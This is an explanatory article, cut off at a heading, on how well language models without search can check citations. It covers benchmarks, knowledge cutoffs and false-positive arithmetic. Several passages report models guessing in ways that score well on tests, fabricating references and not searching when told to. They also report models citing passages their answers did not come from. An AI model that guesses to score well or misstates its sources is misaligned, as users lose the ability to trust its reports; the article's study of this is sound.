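# Checking citations and source credibility with language models that have no web access

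## What does checking a citation involve, and what can a model do without the web?

A citation names the work a statement is based on, with enough detail (authors, title, year, journal or website, often an identifying number) for a reader to find it. Checking one means finding the work and comparing it with what the citing author wrote. Editors, librarians and peer reviewers used to do this by hand, and sometimes skipped it, because a single paper can list fifty or more references. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fabricated citations, which refer to works that do not exist. People also use these models as verifiers, to decide whether a citation is genuine and accurate.

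A model checking a citation often cannot look anything up, so it bases its verdict on the wording of the request and whatever it retained from training. How useful that verdict is depends a good deal on what the user wanted to know, because "check this source" combines several questions.

### Five questions about one reference

Suppose a hospital report says that night shifts double the rate of medication errors. It cites N. Okafor and P. Lindqvist, "Night shifts and medication errors in rural hospitals", *Journal of Ward Practice*, volume 14, 2021, pages 88–97. (The report, the paper and the journal are all invented.)

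A bibliographic record, such as the journal's contents page for volume 14 or an entry in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, shows whether the work exists with the details cited. The details matter as much as the work's existence. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) took 423 faulty citations from real manuscripts and traced 252 of them, each to a single real work. In 185 of these, only the author list was wrong, so a paper with the Okafor title might well exist under other names. A web page that merely repeats the reference doesn't prove that the work exists, since fabricated references get copied too.

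The line between a flawed reference and a fabricated one is a matter of convention. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, who wrote *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* for a company that sells detection software, classify misspelling the title "Deep learning" as "Deep leaning" as a flaw, but crediting the paper to "Samuel LeCun Jackson" as a hallucination. Other verifiers draw the line elsewhere. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for such tools, that moving the line changes which verifier ranks first.

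Checking whether the paper supports the claim is a separate step, and it requires the paper's text. Okafor and Lindqvist might report a doubling, a rise of a fifth, or a doubling in only one of nine wards. Relevance is easier to check, usually from the title or abstract alone. A paper on night shifts and nurses' diets, for example, would be real but irrelevant to the claim.

A citation can link to a working page on the right subject and still not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write reports with web citations, fetching the cited pages and grading each citation. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right subject, but the pages supported the specific facts only 39 to 77% of the time. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and the pages supported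 48% of the facts. Newer versions of these models have since come out and may do better.

The publisher's credibility is harder to establish because no single record contains it, and some judgement is still needed after checking the records. Evidence would include who edits the *Journal of Ward Practice*, whether it sends papers out for review, and whether the website belongs to the journal. Fraudsters sometimes set up a copy of a legitimate journal and collect fees from authors. The reference lists published alongside Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) include a checker for these hijacked journals.

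The last check is whether the work is still current. The journal may have corrected or retracted the paper since 2021, or a larger study may have superseded it. The Retraction Watch Database, whose data Crossref holds, is a good record of retractions, but someone has to read the later literature to check for the rest. The same edition of Retraction Watch links to a reflection, twenty years on, about a *Lancet* case report on codeine and breastfeeding. The report is real and appeared in a famous journal, but it is now retracted.

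### Stored knowledge and the three conditions of access

Training a language model adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. Those weights end up holding a great deal of factual information, called the model's stored or parametric knowledge. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this knowledge lets a model answer factual questions without consulting documents. It is a poor substitute for a library catalogue, which either lists a paper or doesn't. A model may have stored a famous paper almost word for word, only a vague mix of plausible names for a minor one, and hardly anything about most others.

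Stored knowledge also has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which the model's training data contains little or nothing. It often lies many months before the day someone uses the model. Even a paper older than the cutoff may be missing from the training data. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) therefore bases its standard on content. A model should answer if a document in its training data directly contains the answer, and should otherwise reply "I don't know". This standard is sensible, but ordinary users can't apply it because developers seldom publish the training data.

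What a verdict can rest on depends on what the model had to work with:

- In a closed-book judgement, the model has the prompt and its stored knowledge. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of how well models remember obscure facts, uses the strict form: the model receives the question and nothing else, with no sources and no tools.
- In a judgement with the source text supplied, someone has pasted in or attached the cited work. The model can read it but cannot look beyond it.
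- In a judgement with search, the model can query databases or the open web and read what comes back.

However, a model that has been given the text or a search tool may still answer from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed a value in every passage given to a model, so that an answer with the old value could only have come from memory. In 35 cases the model gave such an answer with a citation, and none of the cited passages contained the value. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed commercial chatbots through their web interfaces and found that they did not reliably search even when explicitly told to. A user may therefore believe that the model looked a reference up when it judged it from memory.

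Relevance is the easiest thing for a closed-book model to check about the Okafor reference, because the claim and the title are both in the prompt. A competent reader could compare them without knowing anything else about the paper.

A model that recalls a paper well can confirm that it exists and may detect a wrong co-author. Failing to recall a paper is only weak evidence that it is fabricated, because it may be obscure or newer than the model's training cutoff. Some fabrications can be recognized from the citation alone, such as the papers by "Firstname Lastname" and the preprint number ending in "XXXX" in the list that Shmatko and colleagues published. The list also includes "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap", attributed to the economist Claudia Goldin in the *American Economic Review* for 2014. Goldin does work on this subject and the journal is real, but she wrote no paper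 with that title, and detecting this requires a record of what she has published.

A model can check whether a paper supports a claim only if its training data covered the paper's findings or other people's discussion of them. Otherwise it can only judge whether such a paper might plausibly report the claim, and the Okafor title would fit a doubling, a small rise or no difference. To assess the publisher, a model can repeat the reputation that a journal had in its training data. That data includes quite a lot about *Nature*, but for a journal that changed hands last spring it has either nothing or, worse, an outdated good reputation earned under the old owner.

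Currency is the one question on which a closed-book model cannot give a source a favourable verdict, even in principle. The model may know that a journal retracted a paper before the cutoff and can say so, but it cannot know that a paper still stands today because it has no information about what happened after the cutoff.

### Counting the errors

A verifier can miss bad citations or wrongly flag genuine ones, and one number can't describe both errors. The detection rate is the share of bad citations that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine citations that it flags. Tong and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 3,356 citations that Shi and colleagues had collected from real manuscripts. Of these, 467 were bad because the cited work did not exist or the reference contained a substantial error. The model judged the list once without retrieval and once inside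 a system that fetched bibliographic records and compared them with each reference field by field.

| GPT-5.6 Luna | Bad citations flagged | Bad citations passed | Genuine citations flagged | Genuine citations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 120 | 347 | 54 | 2,835 |
| With retrieved records | 378 | 89 | 54 | 2,835 |

Without retrieval, the detection rate is 120 out of 467, or 26%, and the false-positive rate is 54 out of 2,889, or 1.9%. With records, detection rises to 81% and the false-positive rate stays the same. Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this, because the model without retrieval was right about 88% of the citations, and a verifier that passed every reference unread would have scored 86%.

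Even a false-positive rate of 1.9% can produce many false alarms for each bad citation when bad citations are rare, which is why people who run these tools worry so much about false alarms. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, an audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in the biomedical literature, about one in 24,000. A verifier with Luna's rate would flag roughly 450 genuine references in that literature for every fabricated one it encountered. This comparison is rough because the audit counted only references whose titles match no publication, and a batch of conference submissions may contain a much higher share of bad citations.

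Many verifiers can abstain by returning "uncertain" instead of valid or invalid. This is often the honest answer, but it makes a verifier's score depend on how abstentions are counted. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) submitted 100 known fabrications to a tool that matches references against the Semantic Scholar index. The tool labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as "partial" (a middle verdict) and 6 as verified. Its detection rate is therefore 94% if "partial" counts as a catch and 66% if it doesn't. The test can't yield a false-positive rate because it contained no genuine citations.

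### Where models do the checking, and what is at stake

The simplest case is a user who pastes a bibliography into a chatbot and asks whether it looks right. Nature (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use language models to search the literature and format their reference lists. People who go to court without a lawyer are also tempted to use chatbots to check case citations. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, finds that models are getting better at this when they can search, but notes that poor access to legal records limits what they can check. If a judgment is behind a paywall, a model with search may be little better at checking it than one without.

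Other uses are less visible. A journal or conference can run a model over every reference list it receives, and skipping the lookups makes this faster and cheaper. A judge model, which is a language model that grades texts or answers, may score the sourcing of an AI-written report while seeing only the citations and none of the cited pages. Onweller and colleagues avoided this by giving their judge the retrieved text, but a simpler grading setup can skip that step. Research assistants and search products may also rank or discard sources before anyone reads them, and a filter that relies on the publisher's name is making a closed-book judgment of credibility. Some researchers pursue checking from memory as a goal in its own right, as the title of *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) indicates.

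Fabricated citations create a real need for checking, though the problem is changing. In a 2023 experiment, 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that recent models, with some exceptions, rarely fabricate citations. Published papers did not yet show this improvement in early 2026. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the audit of biomedical papers found a fabricated reference in one paper in 277 during the first seven weeks of the year, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

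In January 2026 GPTZero announced that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a highly selective machine-learning conference, and confirmed 100 hallucinated citations across 53 of them. At least three reviewers had read each paper. The NeurIPS board said in a statement to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that even if 1.1% of the papers had incorrect references, their content was not necessarily invalid. This is partly fair, because an author may have asked a model to format a half-remembered reference to a real work. GPTZero's staff checked every flagged citation by hand, which was necessary because the tool also flags genuine citations. The company says the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but Shi and colleagues, who were presenting a rival system, found that it caught 72% of the bad citations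 in their real-world set and flagged 47% of the genuine ones.

ICLR, another leading conference, ran an automated checker on submissions for its 2026 meeting, comparing each reference with several bibliographic databases and a web search. Even so, ICLR's program chairs reported a "significant false positive rate". For example, the checker would flag a real paper if the citing authors had translated its foreign-language title into English. At least three people therefore reviewed every paper with a flagged reference. The chairs rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references and set up a channel for authors to appeal mistakes.

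## Can a model tell from memory whether a cited work exists?

A model with no search tool can usually recognize a famous paper and reject an obviously fake one. Most references fall between these extremes, and the model's answer then depends on how much its training data contained about the work and, to a surprising degree, on how the question is worded.

### Asking a model about its own references

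*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to use models' memory to check citations. The researchers asked six models for five existing titles on each of 200 computer-science topics, then searched the web for each exact title to determine whether it existed. By that measure, 46.8% of the 1,000 titles from GPT-4, the strongest of the six, did not exist.

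The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. For the direct query, they asked whether the paper exists, sampled ten answers, and recorded the share that contained "yes". For the indirect query, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote the paper, then had the same model estimate, from 0 to 100, how much the author lists overlapped. Detectives similarly interview witnesses separately and ask open questions, because witnesses who all say yes may still differ on the details.

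For one of the paper's examples, the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model answers yes to the direct query. Its answers to the indirect query include three different lists of authors: Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai; Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff; and Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein. No name appears in more than one list, so every pair scores 0 and the average is 0. The title would therefore pass the direct query but fail the indirect one.

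Both methods worked fairly well for GPT-4. When one real title and one invented title were picked at random, the indirect score ranked the real one higher about 88% of the time, compared with 89% for the best direct query and 50% for guessing. Averaging the two kinds of query worked better than either alone. Neither method was much use for the smallest model, a Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

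Consistent answers to the indirect query show only that the words of a title are familiar enough to produce the same names every time, and an invented title can do that if it resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, all three times, attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The query can also fail on a real paper, because the model may have retained the paper's title but not its authors.

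Familiarity is still a useful clue. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields, ran each prompt three times, and compared the 69,557 citations with three bibliographic databases. Citations that a model gave in only one of the three runs matched a record 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. About one in nine of the repeated citations still had no match.

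### Why memory of papers is thin

Most papers appear only rarely in the text that models learn from. In Naser's experiment, models had a lower error rate in language processing and AI (26.6%), where much of the literature is free online, than in structural engineering (50.1%), where most journals require a subscription. The genuine works they cited were also unusually prominent, with a median citation count of about 360 to more than 1,100, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields.

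*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes rare facts mathematically, using birthdays as its main example. Other people's birthdays don't help a model work out a new one, so if a birthday is missing from its training data, the model can only guess. To estimate how often this will happen, the paper uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If a large part of the training data consists of facts mentioned only once, many similar facts are probably missing from it.

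Let N be the number of training examples. Let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate err satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the probability the model gives to the answers it favours with how often those answers occur. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 19% of the time. With only a million examples, the third term would lower the bound by 12 percentage points.

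The proof needs strong assumptions. Each question must have a single right answer that can be written in only one way and is drawn at random from the possible answers, independently of the others. The training data must contain no errors, although real data does, which should increase the error rate. The bound is informative only when δ is small, which is typical of base models, those trained to predict text but not yet trained further to be assistants. Later training can worsen calibration. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never err, which is consistent with the theorem because the program's δ is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants keep guessing because most tests that developers optimize for give no credit for "I don't know".

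Two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala (2023), proved an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and advised against applying it directly to citations, because references probably appear more than once in training data. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to be on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes, though very recent papers may be an exception. They therefore saw no statistical reason why a model must invent references, and suggested limited capacity as another cause, since the weights have to store a great deal besides article titles. The earlier bound also becomes vacuous when the training corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probable those statements are (*Innovation*, 2026).

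Citations also break the theorem's assumption that facts are independent. The title of a book on operations research makes some authors much more likely than others, which is how a model came to credit Hillier and Lieberman with a book they didn't write. So the theorem does not prove that models must fail on references. Naser's figures fit better with the capacity explanation, which is that a model may not retain who wrote a work after only a handful of mentions.

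### The same memory writes and checks

A model is at a further disadvantage when it checks its own references. Kalai and colleagues turn a text generator into a checker that accepts any statement to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. They show that a base model's error rate in generating text is at least about twice this checker's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random falsehoods. But unlike random falsehoods, references that the model has just invented are ones it rated as probable, so a check that relies on the same probabilities will tend to accept them. Indirect queries partly avoid this problem by asking for details that the original output did not contain.

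In two 2026 studies, models citing from memory produced many references that could not be confirmed. The share of citations that Naser could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models to write short, referenced paragraphs on 144 questions under five sets of instructions, with no retrieval. The models produced 17,443 citations, and the highest share confirmed as existing for any model under any set of instructions was 47.5%, for Claude Sonnet when asked for a survey of the literature. Claude Sonnet's share was 38.1% with a plain request and 11.9% when the request specified recent years. Almost all its citations fell within the requested years, so a check of the dates would have found little wrong.

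These results look far worse than Queen and Zou's finding that recent models rarely fabricate citations, probably partly because of the models tested. Zhao and colleagues included GPT-4o and a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, and several of Naser's ten were small, cheap versions. Automatic matching also left Zhao and colleagues with between 36% and 61% of citations "unresolved", depending on the model and instructions. When they checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and they could not settle the other 15.

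### Twelve models without tools

Users more often want a model to check references that someone else wrote, which is what HALLMARK tests. Kim and colleagues built it from 1,036 genuine references and 1,490 bad ones. Nearly all the genuine references are to papers from five major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Most of the bad ones are real references that were deliberately altered. Language models wrote some of the rest, and others come from published papers. The bad references cover 14 types of error, from a publication year in the future to an invented paper with realistic details.

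Twelve models received the references one at a time, with the same prompt and no tools, and had to label each one valid, hallucinated or uncertain. On the main public set of 1,119 references, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 47.6% of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the genuine ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 91.6% and wrongly flagged 16.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 91.1% but wrongly flagged 70.2%. Four small Qwen models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, flagged more than 95% of all references. These rates apply to papers older than the models' knowledge cutoffs, and most models wrongly flag many more genuine references to newer papers.

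The models rarely abstained when given the option, and their stated confidence was often useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2's median stated confidence was 95% both when it was right and when it was wrong.

The hardest errors for most models were swapped authors, where a real title is listed with another paper's authors, and near-miss titles, which differ from the real title by a word or two ("Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need"). The typical model caught roughly half to two-thirds of these, compared with at least 81% of every other main type of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 11% of the swapped authors. Such a reference looks normal because the title, names and conference may all be familiar, and a model can spot the mistake only if it remembers that paper exactly.

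Many of HALLMARK's errors are artificial, so Kim and colleagues also tested four of the models on 341 references written by ChatGPT for the 2023 experiment that Queen and Zou later repeated. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 each caught 96% of the wholly invented articles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 35%. Only 12 references gave the wrong authors for a real article. GPT-5.1 caught 3 of these, and Sonnet 4.6 caught no more. Sonnet's detection rate was 94% on references by GPT-3.5 but 58% on those by the more capable GPT-4, which invented fewer papers and made subtler mistakes. As models improve at writing references, the remaining errors may become harder to catch from memory.

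HALLMARK also partly tests whether a model is especially bad at checking its own inventions. GPT-5.1 wrote nearly all of the machine-generated fakes, and it caught 66% of them, compared with 85% of the altered real references. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B also did worse on these fakes, catching 72% and 73%, so they seem to be hard for models in general. An audit of the public set found that 23 of the 113 machine-generated "fakes" were real papers, so a model can produce a genuine reference even when told to invent one.

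The results depend a good deal on the wording of the prompt. The standard HALLMARK prompt lists the 14 types of error and tells the model to check, among other things, whether the title is plausible and whether the authors are real researchers in the field. Kim and colleagues tried three alternatives on a sample of 150 references. A shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58% to 21%, but its detection rate fell from 91% to 72%. A prompt that encouraged the model to abstain cut Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate from 12% to 1.5% and its detection rate from 91% to 67%. The ranking of the models barely changed. Results can also change over time under the same model name. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Anyone quoting a model's false-positive rate should therefore give the prompt and the date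 of the test.

Polling several models works well for references that the models generate, but less well for judging whether a given reference exists. Naser found that 95.6% of titles supplied by three or more models matched a record, against 16.5% of those supplied by only one. Flagging a reference when at least seven of HALLMARK's twelve models flag it gives a detection rate of 77.9% and a false-positive rate of 19.1%, and Sonnet 4.6 alone does better on both measures. Models that flag too much tend to flag the same genuine papers, so their votes add little independent evidence.

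### What a flag is worth when bad citations are rare

More than half of HALLMARK's references are bad, which is far from normal. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic rate for a conference, though they stress that it is an estimate. In a batch of 10,000 citations, 200 would then be bad and 9,800 genuine. Applying each model's two rates to those numbers gives the following:

| Model | Bad citations flagged (of 200) | Genuine citations flagged (of 9,800) | Share of flags that are correct |
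|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 183 | 1,578 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 182 | 6,880 | 2.6% |

About 10% of the references Sonnet 4.6 flags are bad (183 / (183 + 1,578)), so a person checking its flags would look up eight or nine genuine references for every bad one. DeepSeek-V3.2 is hardly worth running, because picking citations at random would already be right 2% of the time.

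A flag multiplies the odds that a citation is bad by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. This multiplier is 0.476 / 0.050, or about 9.5, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.6, and 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini has the highest multiplier because it flags few citations, but it misses 105 of the 200 bad ones. Among the references it passes, 1.1% are still bad, compared with 0.2% for Sonnet. A conference with few people to check flags might prefer Gemini, while an author who wants to catch every error before submitting, and has time to check more flags, would do better with Sonnet.

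The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on where the references came from. If 30% of the references are bad, as could easily be true of a list that a weak chatbot wrote from memory, 71% of Sonnet's flags are correct. If only 0.5% are bad, less than 3% of its flags are correct. Matching references against bibliographic records first can raise this share considerably.

### When the work is real but the details are wrong

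These rates depend on what counts as a bad citation, and conferences disagree about that. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, tells area chairs in its 2026 instructions to count a reference as hallucinated only if no document has a title close to the one cited. A wrong venue, a swapped author list or a few missing authors is not enough. ICLR's category also included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL, the main conference on language processing, lists hallucinated references as grounds for rejection but does not define them.

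Researchers also differ on what counts as a fabricated citation. Agrawal and colleagues looked only at titles. Shi and colleagues label a citation fake if its title, authors, venue, year or identifier conflicts with the record, with some allowance for name formats and for preprints that were later published. They include authors because a wrong list gives credit to the wrong people. That harm is real, but it is different from citing evidence that does not exist, and a reader can usually still find the paper. Calling such a reference fabricated also accuses the writer who cited it of something much worse than carelessness.

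The matching threshold makes a large difference to the results. Naser's highest error rate, 56.8%, comes from a strict threshold. With a looser one, the ten models' rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%. The looser threshold seems to better identify which works exist, since a spot check found that 71 of 75 near matches were real.

Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types cover real works cited with the wrong venue, publication status, version or number of authors. Kim and colleagues rescored the models on a second test set, counting any flag on such a citation as a false accusation. Sonnet 4.6, which flags 86% of these citations, narrowly lost first place among the twelve models to Opus 4.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which flags 25%, rose from sixth to fourth. The rescoring still counts swapped authors as a hallucination, which ICML's rule would not.

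A verifier could satisfy both camps by reporting "no such work" and "details do not match" as separate verdicts. A model working from memory can make a reasonable attempt at the first, but the second requires exact recall of who wrote a paper and where it appeared, which the models in HALLMARK were worst at.

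## What happens when the cited work is newer than the model's training data?

Nearly all the genuine papers in HALLMARK's main test are old enough to have been in every model's training data. But new manuscripts also cite papers from the past few months, and a model without search has little or no information about those. Many models treat a reference they don't recognize as fake.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

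A developer usually gives one cutoff date for each model, but knowledge tends to decline over several months. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures this decline with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026, 200 for each month. Models answered without any tools, and guessing among the four options scores about 25%. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy that starts at a high level, declines steadily and ends at a low level.

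For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's current small model, accuracy began to decline in October 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, the month Anthropic gives as the cutoff, so the model's knowledge of about the last eight months before its cutoff was incomplete. The timing varied by subject, with accuracy reaching its low level in March 2026 for market movements, in June for industry news and in August for economic policy.

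Part of the reason is probably that people keep writing about an event or a paper for years. Hardly anyone has cited a paper that came out a month before the cutoff, and few indexes or reading lists include it. It may appear in the training data once or twice, if at all.

Models' recall of exact details can drop sharply for newer material. Li and colleagues also asked models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on 87% of the results published before its accuracy began to decline, but only 31% of those published after its accuracy had reached the low level. Some of the 31% are probably lucky guesses, since an answer within 10% of the true figure counted as correct.

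The cutoff can also differ between parts of the training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data* for the date to which a model's knowledge of a particular resource extends. They estimated it by testing models on successive versions of the same resource, and found that it often differed greatly from the date the developer reported. One cause is that new crawls of the web still contain many old copies of pages. A model might therefore know last spring's news but not the papers a journal has published in the past two years.

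A model can also know about work published after its stated training cutoff. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *Re-Search* (2026) lists a cutoff of about May 2025, based on the company's own summary of its training data, and an outside estimate of July 2025. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers don't offer these dates as a guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The release date is the only firm limit, and it holds only if the developer doesn't later add new information to the instructions the model receives.

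### Cutoffs of the models in use in late 2026

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its current models: Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), gives March 2026 but notes that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. It doesn't name the domains, so a user can't tell whether they include recent journal articles.

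The table compares several developers' dates with the month in which Li and colleagues found that accuracy had reached its low level.

| Model | Released | Cutoff stated by developer | Accuracy reaches low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
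| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17 October 2026 | none listed | June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | none listed | March 2026 |

The measured dates are estimates for financial facts, and some are rough. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions, most of the dates they got for GPT-5.6 Sol fell between March and June.

Anthropic publishes both a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a training data cutoff. For Haiku 4.5, an older model, the reliable cutoff was February 2025 and the training data cutoff was July 2025. In Li and colleagues' test of financial facts, its accuracy fell from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February, which is close to guessing. It had learned hardly any of the financial facts from several months that its training data covered, so a user who relied on the July date would have trusted the model too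 much.

A model's knowledge becomes more out of date the longer the model is in use. GPT-6 Astra came out four months after its cutoff, so in early December 2026 a seven-month-old paper can be too new for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 and says the company will not retire the model before September 2027. Search can fill the gap, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that a model with search may not recognize that a question depends on recent information.

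### Why unfamiliarity stops being evidence

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of genuine references. It also "recognizes" 5% of fabricated ones, because a few of them resemble works it knows. When it doesn't recognize a reference, the odds that the reference is fabricated go up by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (1 − recognition rate for fakes) / (1 − recognition rate for real works) = 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

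If 2% of all references are fabricated, about 16% of those the model doesn't recognize are fabricated. An unrecognized reference is therefore worth looking up, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone of fabrication.

The model has never seen works published after its cutoff, so it can recognize one only by mistake, when the title or authors resemble something older. This should happen about as often with real works as with invented ones, say 5% of the time for both. The model then fails to recognize 95% of each, so the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1. Failing to recognize a reference therefore provides no information about whether the work exists, and the chance that an unrecognized reference is fabricated stays at 2%.

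Between these two cases, a model's failure to recognize a work quickly becomes weaker evidence that the work is fake. In the table, the recognition rate for fakes stays at 5% while the rate for real works varies.

| Real works recognized | Likelihood ratio if not recognized | Chance of a fake if not recognized (2% overall) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5 | 16% |
| 70% | 3.2 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 4% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.4% |
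| 5% | 1.0 | 2% |

Once a model recognizes only half of real works, its failure to recognize a work has lost most of its value as evidence that the work is fake. Recognition remains useful for longer, because the model is then still ten times as likely to recognize a real work as a fake one (50% against 5%). For papers from the thinly covered months before the model's cutoff, recognition is therefore still good evidence that a paper exists, but the model has little basis for rejecting papers it doesn't recognize. The same is true of obscure papers of any age.

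The calculation covers only recognition. A placeholder name in the author list still counts against a reference, however recent it is.

### False alarms on recent papers

Kim and colleagues built an additional test set from 300 genuine machine-learning papers published in 2024 and 2025 and 148 bad references. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the genuine papers. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41.1% on the older papers to 75.9% on the newer ones.

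The table shows seven of the models. The last two columns give the multiplier for a flag, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. All figures come from runs in May 2026, so the figures for the two Claude models differ from the September results given earlier.

| Model | Genuine flagged, 2021–23 | Genuine flagged, 2024–25 | Value of a flag, 2021–23 | Value of a flag, 2024–25 |
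|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.1% | 88.7% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 10.4 | 9.8 |

Most models also caught more of the bad references in the recent set, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Llama 4 Maverick's detection rate rose from 61% to 94% while its flags became almost worthless, so the detection rate alone would wrongly suggest that the model had improved.

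The results by year come even closer to a ratio of 1. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, wrongly flagged 56.2% of the genuine papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025, which was all but one of the 2025 papers on which it gave a verdict. It also flagged every bad reference in the 2025 group. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is August 2025, wrongly flagged 28.0% of the genuine 2024 papers and 56.8% of the 2025 ones. Several of the 2025 conferences had published their papers before August, so the higher rate for that year fits with thin coverage in the training data of the months just before the cutoff.

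The wording of the prompt may have raised the 2025 figures. It lists a future year among the possible errors but doesn't give the current date, so a model whose training data ends in 2024 could mistake the year of a genuine 2025 paper for an error. Repeating the test with the current date in the prompt would show how much this affected the figures.

A later cutoff seems to help, but other factors also affect the error rate. Qwen3-235B has a cutoff of June 2025 but wrongly flagged 80.9% of the recent papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash share a cutoff of January 2025, yet Pro wrongly flagged 25.0% and Flash 59.5%. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the training Pro received after learning to predict text. That is possible, but Pro is also the more capable model and may recall more papers.

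### Why two Claude models held up

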